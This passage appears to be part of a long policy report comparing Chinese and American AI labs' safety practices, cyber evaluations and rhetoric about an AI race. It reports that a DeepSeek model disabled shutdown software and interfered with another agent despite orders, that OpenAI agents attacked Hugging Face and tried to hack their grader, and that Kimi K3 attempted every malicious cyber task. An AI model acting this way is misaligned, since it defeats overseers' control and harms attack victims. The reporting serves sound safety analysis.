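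CAISI tested Kimi K3 together with Britain's AI Security Institute, which makes an American bias in the results less likely. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, the day after Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying Fable.

One test simulated an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The testers concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended businesses by itself if somebody told it to and gave it access to the network, though the simulation had no defenders or alarms.

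On the Chrome test, K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. CAISI's earlier report had given GLM-5.2 a score of 21 per cent, so differences of a few points mean little. K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, which is the most serious result an attacker can achieve. The leading American models did so on about half of the 41 tasks. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the tasks.

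Washington could use these findings to argue either that China is well behind or that its models are dangerous. Both are true of K3. It is worse at hacking than the best American models, but Moonshot can't take back the model's weights.

### Chinese models or open models?

These tests do not clearly show how much of the problem is specific to Chinese models and how much comes from open weights. CAISI compared GLM-5.2's safeguards with those of closed American models, which it tested with all their public protections switched on. These include classifiers, which are separate programs that monitor a conversation and block it if it turns dangerous. Zhipu may run similar filters on its own service, but CAISI did not test that service.

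The comparison is fair to the extent that criminals can also download a model and run it without filters. The new safety index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) is based on the same reasoning, and tests closed models through their makers' own services and open ones without safety classifiers. CAISI adds that a skilled user can remove an open model's refusals, so its results show only the minimum that such a model can be made to do. This applies equally to American open models. Whitehead's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (2026) reported in December on a tracker of how AI agents behave, which also found that open-weight models as a group did worst.

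Meta is a rough comparison because it was for years the main American publisher of open-weight models. In the Future of Life Institute's index, it scored much better than Zhipu and Alibaba on documentation but worse on current harms. France's Mistral, which also publishes open models, came last overall. A proper comparison would test Chinese and American open models of similar ability on the same dangerous tasks, with the same filters on or off.

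Holistic AI's 2025 tests suggest that a model's country of origin is a poor guide to how well it resists jailbreaks. According to TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge*, Claude and a model from China's MiniMax resisted every time, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 resisted 97 per cent of the time. DeepSeek resisted 87 per cent of the time and Moonshot's Kimi K2 only 42 per cent. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models scored 84 and 32 per cent. Holistic AI sells AI oversight tools, so it has an interest in finding problems, and these models are now old, but country of origin can't easily explain a 52-point gap between two models from the same company.

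### DeepSeek's own tests and Chinese testers

DeepSeek's technical report for R1, released with the model in January 2025, focused on reasoning and coding. The company published a safety assessment that September, alongside a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper in *Nature*. DeepSeek rated the model itself as moderately safe, about level with an older version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and as considerably safer when the company's risk-control system screened conversations. People who download R1 do not get that system, so the lower rating applies to them unless they build their own.

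DeepSeek did not do this regularly. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* reported that the company did not appear to have run any safety tests before releasing V3.2 in December 2025. Its next major model, V4 Pro, trailed the American leaders by about eight months in CAISI's tests, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

The most detailed recent tests of DeepSeek come from China. Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations of V4.1 Flash in October 2026. It paid for the tests itself and used the same public service as any customer, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). The model did better than earlier V4 versions in several scenarios, including some involving blackmail and access to dangerous tools.

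The model did worse when something threatened to interrupt its work. It disabled the shutdown software in 39 per cent of tests when warned of a coming shutdown, but in only 2 per cent when explicitly instructed to allow it. In a separate long task, it stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite orders not to interfere. The drop to 2 per cent is encouraging because it means a careful operator can prevent most of the trouble with an explicit instruction. But the model often seemed to detect that it was being tested, so it may behave differently in ordinary use.

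Fangcun named the company and the model, which is unusual in China. The state-affiliated academy CAICT runs the country's most regular safety tests, with help from the industry alliance behind the 2024 commitments. In July 2025 it tested 15 models, nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable". ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) points out that CAICT published most of its results without saying which model was which. Such results may help the companies fix their models, but they don't show customers which two are high risk.

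CAISI, an American agency, has reasons to publicise the faults of Chinese models, while CAICT, a Chinese agency, has reasons to spare the companies embarrassment. Both nonetheless agree that the models have real weaknesses.

### What visitors heard in the labs

In spring 2026, a group of American and British writers and engineers toured the labs of DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot, Alibaba and several others. Two of the visitors wrote at length about safety, but their accounts are not independent because they travelled together and heard many of the same conversations.

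Their hosts also stood to gain from the visit. Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* warns that the people the visitors met were doing their best to make a good impression. The Beijing News, a Chinese newspaper, quoted an anonymous source who called the visit a good opportunity to spread the influence of Chinese models abroad. Matt White of the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software, was a sympathetic guest, and his *Eight Days in China* describes long dinners and friendships that go back years.

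White found safety "present, not dominant". Most of the big labs employed safety researchers, and he thought their work was genuine, but they talked mainly about moderating content, complying with regulations and preventing misuse. He heard little about the extinction risks that people discuss at Anthropic and OpenAI.

At Moonshot, technicians told the visitors that safety research was "overrated". They saw little need to study the dangers of superintelligence when the company had so little compute. One technician was more worried about jobs. These remarks are more believable because hosts who want to please foreigners don't usually volunteer such views. Staff at several labs said they cared about the immediate problems of current models and not about AGI, although Liang Wenfeng and Tang Jie both describe AGI as their companies' goal.

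A developer who trained agents said the hardest part was stopping them from hacking websites. His team had written its own internal safety framework, drawing partly on the work of METR, an American organisation that tests AI models. This qualifies the index's findings, because a lab that publishes no framework may still have one, though outsiders can't hold it to rules they haven't seen.

The visitors met hardly any hostility to the United States. Technicians used Claude to write code despite Anthropic's ban on Chinese users, and trusted Western rankings more than Chinese ones. White says every researcher he spoke to read X daily, although China blocks it. During his trip, a committee of the US Congress advanced a bill against distillation, and Beijing told Moonshot and others to refuse American investment unless they had permission. Neither seemed to change the conversation among engineers.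 Using a rival's product every day is better evidence of respect than anything they said over dinner, since people are naturally polite about a guest's country.

### Does nationalist framing explain the record?

Zhipu, the most nationalist of the four companies, has closer to the best safety record than the worst. Tang Jie wrote that Zhipu must serve national strategy, yet the company signed the Seoul pledge, answered the institute's questionnaire and got the highest grade of the three Chinese companies graded. Moonshot's leaders avoid national language, but its technicians called safety research overrated, and K2 did badly against jailbreaks. DeepSeek did worse than Alibaba, and Liang talks about safety even less than Eddie Wu does. Four companies are too few to establish a pattern, and the index predates Tang's letter. Still, xAI and Mistral also failed, so companies can neglect safety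 without being motivated by Chinese patriotism.

The technicians at Moonshot blamed scarce compute. That can explain why a lab does little compute-heavy research, since chips used to study a model's inner workings can't be used to train the next one, but not why it lacks published frameworks, which take no chips to write. Simple tests also need little compute. CAISI's set of malicious cyber requests, for example, has only 30 questions. Lingua Sinica noticed that labs with plenty of compute also tend to leave problems for later.

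White says that most Chinese labs deliberately stay small, and that the researchers he met were about 25 years old on average. In a small lab, anyone who works on safety has less time for other work, which may also partly explain DeepSeek's silence. This explanation fits Alibaba poorly, because the company is far larger than the others and has a security team in addition to Qwen's own staff, yet its grade is practically the same as Zhipu's.

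Chinese regulation fits the evidence better than either. The rules focus on what a model says to the public and are much less strict about dangerous abilities. Companies need the internet regulator's approval to offer their models in China. Zhang Linghan, a Chinese law professor cited in ChinAI, says the rules for frontier AI don't require regular red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. They depend mainly on researchers' ethics and on prompt reports to the government. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that the authorities were still concerned with data leaks and hallucinations when they began work on a new safety benchmark in July 2026.

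If a company did little more than what these rules reward, its models would refuse openly harmful requests, and it would publish hardly anything about cyberattacks or loss of control. Zhipu and Alibaba have records close to this, and GLM-5.2 fits the pattern because it reacted more to stated intentions than to dangerous work. The institute also attributes the Chinese companies' ratings largely to their regulatory environment.

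The belief that trailing models are less dangerous probably matters too. It may be what the Moonshot technicians meant, since a lab that doesn't expect to build superintelligence soon has little reason to study it. The belief was more reasonable in the spring than it is now, because three months later Moonshot released a model that completed a simulated network attack without help. A trailing model that is open can also do harm that a better model behind filters did not.

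Of the explanations, commercial pressure comes closest to a race. Lingua Sinica reports that competition was pushing companies to release agents as fast as possible, before anyone had worked out how to control them. The account describes companies competing for customers and does not suggest that the engineers were hurrying to beat the United States.

National language may do more harm in arguments about open weights. The researchers the visitors met liked openness because it spread their work and built their reputations, while people in policy and communications described it as a gift from China to the world. One respected policy expert told the group that Chinese safety researchers worried about powerful models reaching any ordinary individual. When asked directly whether open source was a concern, the expert paused, said no, and explained that it helps poorer countries develop.

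## What American lab leaders say about China, and how their safety rules refer to rivals

American lab leaders have called a Chinese lead in AI dangerous, sometimes directly to their own government, while Chinese founders rarely say the same of an American lead. Three documents from the first half of 2025 describe what the American leaders feared and wanted.

### Amodei's essay on DeepSeek

In January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, which argued that the model had not weakened the case for export controls. He predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027 and would take millions of chips to build. American companies would certainly have the chips. If China got them too, he thought, it could devote more talent and money to military uses than the United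 States, and might take a commanding lead "not just for AI but for everything". If China did not get them, America and its allies would have such systems to themselves for a time, and might make that lead last because AI can help to build better AI.

He asked Washington to enforce the export controls well, close the loopholes and ban Nvidia's H20, which was still legal to sell to China. He had already argued for stronger controls a few weeks before R1 appeared, so he was repeating an earlier view.

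Much of the essay is arithmetic meant to reassure readers. Amodei guessed that the cost of training a model of given ability was falling about fourfold a year. He also estimated that DeepSeek's V3, the model underlying R1, was behind the leading American models by a factor of about two. He therefore expected a model like V3 to cost about an eighth as much to train as American models developed a year earlier, and he judged V3 to be on that trend at best. He thought it roughly matched American models seven to ten months older.

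Amodei also relied on a report that DeepSeek had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, and guessed that this was within a factor of two or three of what the big American labs had. If Liang Wenfeng's later figure of about 20,000 was right, the export controls had hurt DeepSeek more than Amodei thought. That would support his belief that the controls work, but weaken his claim that they were not the main reason for DeepSeek's efficiency.

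Amodei, who had evidently read or heard DeepSeek's interviews, wrote that its staff came across as "smart, curious researchers who just want to make useful technology". He did not regard them as adversaries, but he objected that they answered to an authoritarian government that had violated human rights and behaved aggressively abroad. Liang's remarks reassured Amodei about Liang himself but did not change the policy Amodei wanted.

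He wrote that companies in democracies must have better models than China's to prevail, which is a reason to hurry. But he proposed to secure the lead mainly by slowing China down, and he did not ask for looser safety rules at home.

### OpenAI's submission to the White House

OpenAI asked for much more in its submission of 13 March 2025 for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Lehane (2025), then the company's vice president for global affairs, signed the submission. He opened with the president's pledge to sustain American dominance, and warned that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. He wrote that R1 was noteworthy less for its abilities than as a gauge of the contest, and that it showed America's lead was "not wide and is narrowing".

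He described mostly political and commercial dangers. Beijing could demand users' data from DeepSeek or compel it to manipulate its models, which would matter if power grids or other critical systems ran on them. Beijing could also press poorer countries to adopt Chinese AI in return for infrastructure money.

Lehane's requests covered most of what an AI company could want from a government:

- relief from state AI laws, of which legislators had proposed 781 that year
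- export controls that sort countries into three tiers, with China in the lowest
- a ban on Chinese chips such as Huawei's, and on risky Chinese models, in allied countries' data centres
- the right to train on copyrighted material
- public support for data centres and power lines
- faster government purchases of AI.

Lehane's first request was to exempt companies that joined a voluntary federal scheme from state rules on the security of frontier models. His example was SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor had vetoed in 2024. He argued that such laws would help China because states can enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. He is partly right, since a state can do little about weights that a Chinese lab has already published. But the argument would count against almost any safety law, however good. He went further on copyright, writing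 that "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers could use all the data they liked and American ones could not.

Lehane also called DeepSeek "state-subsidized, state-controlled", without giving evidence for either. Liang's hedge fund had paid for the company, which took no outside money for another 15 months. His legal point about user data was stronger, because Chinese law does require companies to comply with official demands. Lehane also treated the fact that DeepSeek's models would explain identity fraud and piracy as a reflection of the Party's attitude to American property. That is hard to accept, because two Qwen models from the same company differed by 52 points in the jailbreak tests described earlier.

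Other Americans rejected the framing at once. The Internet Governance Project (2025), an academic group at Georgia Tech, called it an "increasingly tiresome trope" already applied to Huawei and TikTok, and accused OpenAI of asking the government to ban a competitor. That slightly overstates the request, because Lehane proposed the ban on models as one of several possible security conditions for data centres in allied countries. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI #11* that the company had gone "full jingoism in the first paragraph". Mowshowitz, who worries a great deal about AI risk, found Anthropic's submission to the same consultation more thoughtful but disliked how far it played down the risk of human extinction. If he is right, both companies judged that this administration would rather hear about China.

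Lehane had changed his position on state laws by the following summer. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, welcomed frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois as steps towards a national standard. Chinese models were by then much stronger than R1, so by the reasoning used in 2025, the case against such laws should have become stronger.

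### The report on Zhipu

The third document, also from OpenAI, was about Zhipu, a company few Americans had heard of. In late June 2025 *Chinese Progress at the Front*, OpenAI's newsletter for Washington readers, described Zhipu's efforts to sell AI systems to governments in South-East Asia, the Middle East and Africa. Some came as a ready-made box with Huawei hardware. OpenAI counted more than $1.4 billion of state-backed investment in Zhipu and noted its leaders' meetings with officials, including Premier Li Qiang.

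The danger this time was that Zhipu would lock Chinese systems and standards into new markets before American or European rivals could. OpenAI, one of those rivals, had launched OpenAI for Countries a month earlier, which offers governments much the same thing, as Axios' *OpenAI flags China's global ambitions* (2025) pointed out. The newsletter contained no request to the government, but it advertised the programme.

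It also contains a rare case of an American lab quoting a Chinese executive's nationalist language as evidence. Zhipu's chairman, Liu Debing, had said that the company hoped to "contribute China's AI power to the world". The statement is mildly nationalist and also a sales pitch, and OpenAI used it to support its own sales pitch. In the same issue, OpenAI described itself as cautiously optimistic about AI and complained about people in the industry who scare the public without offering solutions.

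### OpenAI's clause on rivals

A company's safety rules are the best place to look for an effect of this talk on safety, because changes to them leave a record. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines levels of dangerous ability, such as "High" and "Critical", and the safeguards a model needs at each level. It took its present form on 15 April 2025, a month after the submission to the White House, and gained a clause on competitors.

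All Global News' *OpenAI May Loosen AI Safeguards Amidst Competition* quotes OpenAI's announcement that if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". The reasoning is about marginal risk. If anyone can already get dangerous help from a competitor's unguarded model, OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm than they used to but burden the company as much as before.

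OpenAI set four conditions for adjusting its requirements. It must first confirm that the risks in the world really have changed. It must also announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Fortune (2025) described the change more starkly, reporting that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model once a rival had released a similar one. OpenAI had previously promised to release nothing above "medium" risk.

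The conditions are real limits, but OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met most of them. The last condition is also weaker than it sounds, because if the competitor has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could drop most of its own and still have more than the competitor.

The clause covers any developer and does not name China. It could apply to a company like Moonshot, which published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026 even though government testers had found the model's safeguards weak. It is debatable, however, whether K3 is dangerous enough to count.

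Three weeks later OpenAI published an account of its safety measures, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company had tightened its rules rather than loosening them, because of problems with its own models. One unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face's systems, and another, Astra, appeared to have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI stopped one type of training on its next models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that type on hold. It also began to monitor its models far more closely, which takes up roughly a fifth of the computing power used to run them.

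OpenAI said in the same post that it would revise the framework. It was still applying the 2025 version on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* confirmed Astra's rating. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers the requirements of Californian and European law, which bind the company even if a rival is careless.

### Anthropic's promises, and what can cancel them

Anthropic went further in rewriting its rules. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, but the company would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to act.

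On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with a policy in which competitors are central. The version now in force, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July and separates what the company will do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow the industry recommendations on its own. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research.

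What remains of the promise to delay depends on what competitors are doing.

| What Anthropic knows about its competitors | What it promises |
|---|---|
| None will soon have a model as capable as its own | To delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained |
| All those with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs |
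| One has a better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

The first two promises apply to "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress by automating research. Neither promise to delay applies if even one competitor is close behind and careless, the case that worries people most, because Anthropic would then be neither clearly ahead nor surrounded by careful rivals. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in that case, but it does not promise to.

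That competitor could be a Chinese lab. Liang and Tang Jie both want models that do AI research by themselves, and neither of their companies has published a safety framework. It could also be an American lab, such as Elon Musk's xAI, which the Future of Life Institute's experts also gave a failing grade. The clauses name no country, and whether they apply depends on what a competitor can build and how it protects what it builds, regardless of its founder's patriotism or hostility.

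The policy makes it harder for Anthropic to use rivals as an excuse without saying so publicly. If Anthropic judges that AI is putting the world at high risk, and goes ahead partly because others would cause the risk anyway, it must publish what it knows about those others and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe its efforts to warn the public and encourage regulation. When this argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report, which two executives would normally approve.

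Anthropic wrote in July that the situation it feared, in which one lab pauses and others race past, "has not yet arisen". By its own account, it gave up the firmer promise in anticipation of a problem. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from an AI governance research centre, confirms that the company dropped its commitment to pause but did not lower any existing safeguard. Its writers' first reaction was nonetheless "rather negative". According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its word, and some concluded that no lab's safety commitments were worth much. The four revisions since February have not changed the policy's basic terms. One of them, in April, stated explicitly that Anthropic may pause even when the policy does not require it to.

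Google DeepMind had taken a similar position in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It recommended some protections for the whole industry, because they do little good unless every leading lab adopts them, and said its own adoption might depend on what other labs did. The passage is looser than OpenAI's clause because it does not define what would count as a failure by others or require an announcement. It also does not single out Chinese labs.

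### How hostile talk could make a race less safe

Rhetoric doesn't directly trigger any of the three companies' rules, but it could still affect how carefully people behave. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, shows one way this could happen, using a mathematical model of competing AI teams.

In the simplest case, two teams each know how strong the other is. Each chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its AI will turn out safe. Precautions slow a team down. The weaker team trails by Δ, so it can win only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's. A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if the other team wins safely, where e measures how much the team minds losing to that opponent.

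Suppose the leader chooses safety level s. A follower that accepts defeat can expect s(1 − e). One that cuts corners to get ahead can expect slightly less than s − Δ. Cutting corners pays when

s − Δ > s(1 − e), or s > Δ / e.

The leader's safety level therefore can't exceed Δ / e, its lead divided by the follower's hostility, without tempting the follower to overtake. With a lead of 0.2 and hostility of 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of up to 0.4. If the follower's hostility doubles to 1, the limit falls to 0.2.

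The follower's hostility limits the leader here, and in practice the leader can only estimate it. An American lab that believes Chinese labs would do anything to avoid losing has a reason to cut its own precautions, even if the belief is wrong. Liang's interviews should therefore have made American labs a little more relaxed. Amodei did read them that way, but he was estimating the hostility of the Chinese government, which the founders could not speak for.

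The formula also supports the best argument for export controls, which is that a longer lead gives the leader more room for safety. Doubling the lead offsets a doubling of hostility. Someone who wins tighter controls by warning loudly about China may increase both the lead and the hostility, and we cannot determine from the model which effect is larger. Anthropic's policy follows the same logic, committing the company to the most caution when it is clearly ahead.

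The model is limited by its assumptions that the winner takes everything, which Zhang Peng of Zhipu doubts, and that precautions always slow development. It also has no data behind it, like much of the later work on race rhetoric. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race could encourage corner-cutting even if nobody was yet racing. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence of a Chinese drive to dominate the world through AGI, and that acting as though China had such a drive could create one. His argument about the evidence seems stronger for the Chinese state than for Chinese companies. Beijing's AI plans still concentrate on applying present-day AI, but Liang, Tang and Eddie Wu have all since said that they are working towards AGI or something beyond it.

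### What moved the American rules

There is no sign that anything a Chinese founder said led an American lab to change its safety rules. The clearest American responses to Chinese executives' statements were Amodei's compliment and OpenAI's quotation from Liu Debing, and neither concerned safety rules. The most nationalist statements came too late to influence Anthropic's rewrite of its policy, which was three months before Liang's investor meeting and more than four months before Tang's letter.

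R1 more plausibly influenced the American labs. It clearly affected what they asked of Washington, because Amodei and Lehane both built their arguments around it. OpenAI added its clause three months after R1, and an open model with weak safeguards is the kind of release the clause describes. But the clause applies equally to Meta or xAI, and the timing alone cannot show which company OpenAI had in mind.

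OpenAI also had other reasons to hurry. With the new framework, it introduced more automated testing to keep up with faster releases. The Decoder noted reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, which came out in 2023, before most Americans had heard of any Chinese lab.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the company's rewrite of its safety rules by telling Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer reported. In a statement relayed by Firstpost, the company blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. Neither statement names a country. Anthropic was thinking about China that week, since it had accused three Chinese labs of distillation the day before, but it presented those labs as copying its models. The competitors that could pull ahead of Anthropic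 in February 2026 were mainly OpenAI and Google. Tang had just told his colleagues in Beijing that the gap with the Americans might be widening.

OpenAI's pause in August suggests that Chinese progress does not automatically make American labs less careful. OpenAI accepted what it called great cost and delay within weeks of K3's release and the White House's accusations against Moonshot. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, mentioned the competition as a reason for stronger defences. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that he told reporters the company felt an urgency "to prepare for the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI". One pause after an embarrassing break-in does not prove that OpenAI would stop again if a Chinese lab were about to overtake it.

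The two sides have affected each other more through chips than through words. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued within days of Nvidia's crash that the controls might be speeding up China's progress by forcing its engineers to do more with less. Amodei disagreed, based on that estimate of 50,000 chips. Liang told his investors that companies were making Huawei's chips work only because they could not buy enough of Nvidia's, which mostly supports Brookings, but his account also supports Amodei, because DeepSeek could not train a model the size of the largest American ones. Amodei's essay may have helped the case for the short-lived restriction on the H20 that April, but the main controls date from 2022, before any of these leaders had said much about the other side.

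## The September 2026 call to slow AI development and the Chinese replies

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay asking the leading AI labs to slow down and Washington to keep advanced chips out of China. Within a month Chinese officials, state media, a DeepSeek engineer and a Huawei chairman had responded in public, so this is the closest the two sides have come to a direct exchange about safety.

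### The employees' letter of July

Staff at the American labs had raised the idea first. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that the leading labs thought they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI's abilities might then grow faster than people could learn to understand or control them. The letter had 1,134 signatures when Stan (2026) reported it on 28 July in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. One signatory was Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, who had said in February that promises by a single company made little sense while competitors raced ahead.

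The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools that would make a slowdown possible, because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Their statement does not mention China or call any country's progress a threat. A researcher at Zhipu or Moonshot could have signed it, except that it is addressed to the American government.

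### Amodei's two requests

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further and gave two reasons. First, he wrote that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, he was alarmed by the break-in at Hugging Face. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and had tried to hack the program grading them. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

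Amodei had seen little point in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. Now he thought that even an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law stands in the way.
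3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, and take seriously the difficulty of checking that everyone complies.

Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" within hours, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would take similar steps, according to Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026).

Amodei's other request was about China. He wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". He thought that Chinese projects would take risks with alignment that American companies were carefully avoiding, and that even if nothing went wrong, China could dominate democracies militarily. He therefore asked Washington to stop sales of powerful chips and chipmaking machines to China, and to act against smuggling and the remote use of data centres in other countries (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He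 also wanted a crackdown on distillation.

Together these measures would block most of the known ways round the chip shortage. Liang Wenfeng told his investors that DeepSeek could get "noncompliant" chips, Alibaba has spent heavily on data centres abroad, and Anthropic accuses all four companies of distilling Claude.

### Why the requests may depend on each other

Amodei links the two requests by arguing that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, because Chinese labs would overtake them if they slowed by more. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that America can't simply stop while China continues. But he objects that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it, since a better model does not by itself build drones or train their operators.

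Some arithmetic shows what the chip controls would add. Suppose American labs lead by L months. They slow to a fraction s of their normal pace, while Chinese labs move at a fraction r of that same pace. The lead shrinks by r − s months every month, so it lasts L / (r − s) months. Compared with going at full speed, the American labs gain

(1 − s) × L / (r − s)

months for safety work before the Chinese labs draw level.

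American government testers found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was roughly eight months behind American models. If American labs with an eight-month lead go at half speed while Chinese labs keep up the full pace, the Americans gain eight months. Amodei's point is that in that case the gain equals the lead, however much the Americans slow down. If a shortage of chips holds Chinese labs to three-quarters of the full pace, the gain doubles to 16 months. If Chinese labs agree to go at half speed too, the lead never runs out.

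An eight-month lead is therefore too short for the year or two that Amodei wants. He needs either tighter controls or China's agreement, and agreement would give him far more time. The calculation is too pessimistic, though, because it assumes that an American slowdown wouldn't slow China. Chinese labs that learn from American models would have less to learn from if new ones came out more slowly.

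The controls may also make an agreement impossible. In ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on frontier safety would consist of if Washington wants it from Beijing while denying Beijing frontier compute.

### Why Chinese readers suspected containment

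Most Chinese critics concluded that safety was an excuse for chip restrictions, and they could cite Amodei's own words. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) reports that he mentioned China 12 times and predicted that his measures would significantly widen America's lead over the next three to five years. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms commentator, told the newspaper that Amodei contradicted himself by asking for China's cooperation while trying to hold China back.

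The timing strengthened the suspicion. Four days before the essay, three American security agencies had accused Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation. Reuters had just reported that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation of around $2 trillion. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Chinese open models were competing with Anthropic on cost and performance, and The Wall Street Journal noted that Anthropic had not slowed its own work.

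That last complaint is weaker than it looks, because Amodei never promised that Anthropic would slow down alone, and his second step depends on other companies doing the same. The argument about the share sale is hard to test, because no result could count in Amodei's favour. Zhang Xiaorong, who runs a technology institute in Beijing, told Global Times that talk of a slowdown would let Anthropic present disappointing growth as responsible leadership. On this reasoning, faster growth would have proved Anthropic hypocritical.

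Amodei's record is better evidence, and it partly supports the critics. He called for tighter chip controls in January 2025, long before he asked anyone to slow down, so he evidently wants them whether or not a slowdown happens. But that also means he did not invent the China argument to help a share sale in 2026.

In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Irene Zhang (2026) thinks many Chinese readers miss this because they underestimate how much Americans believe what they say. At a machine-learning conference in Seoul that summer, Zhang explained to a Chinese attendee that Amodei prefers democracy and thinks AI will bring enormous power, so he wants democracies to have it first. The man was baffled that there was nothing more to it. Zhang writes that analysts in Beijing look for the real motive in balance sheets and polls.

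Many Americans were just as suspicious. David Sacks, a former White House AI official, called the proposal regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to protect itself. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya said that Amodei wanted to stop open source and concentrate power in Anthropic.

### What Beijing actually said

English-language reports mixed up several Chinese statements. Stan wrote that China's commerce ministry had called the essay further proof that the United States seeks technological hegemony. But Xinhua published that statement on 9 September, three days before the essay appeared, and the ministry was responding to the security agencies' accusation about distillation.

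| Date | Speaker | Responding to | Main point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 September | Commerce Ministry | US advisory on distillation | Washington wants technological hegemony and a monopoly on compute |
| 13 September | Global Times, in an editorial | Amodei's essay | The essay is a "Cold War playbook" for AI |
| 14 September | Foreign Ministry | A Reuters question about the slowdown call | Threat narratives and confrontation are in nobody's interest |
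| 15 September | Foreign Ministry | A follow-up question from Bloomberg | Safeguards against loss of control must keep up with the technology |

The commerce ministry gave the angriest official reply, in defense of Chinese companies. Its spokesperson called distillation a normal and neutral technique that American firms also use on Chinese models, and complained about user agreements that exclude whole regions, as Anthropic's excludes China. The spokesperson threatened countermeasures if Washington suppressed Chinese AI companies, but said that the two presidents had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI and that China wanted it to be constructive.

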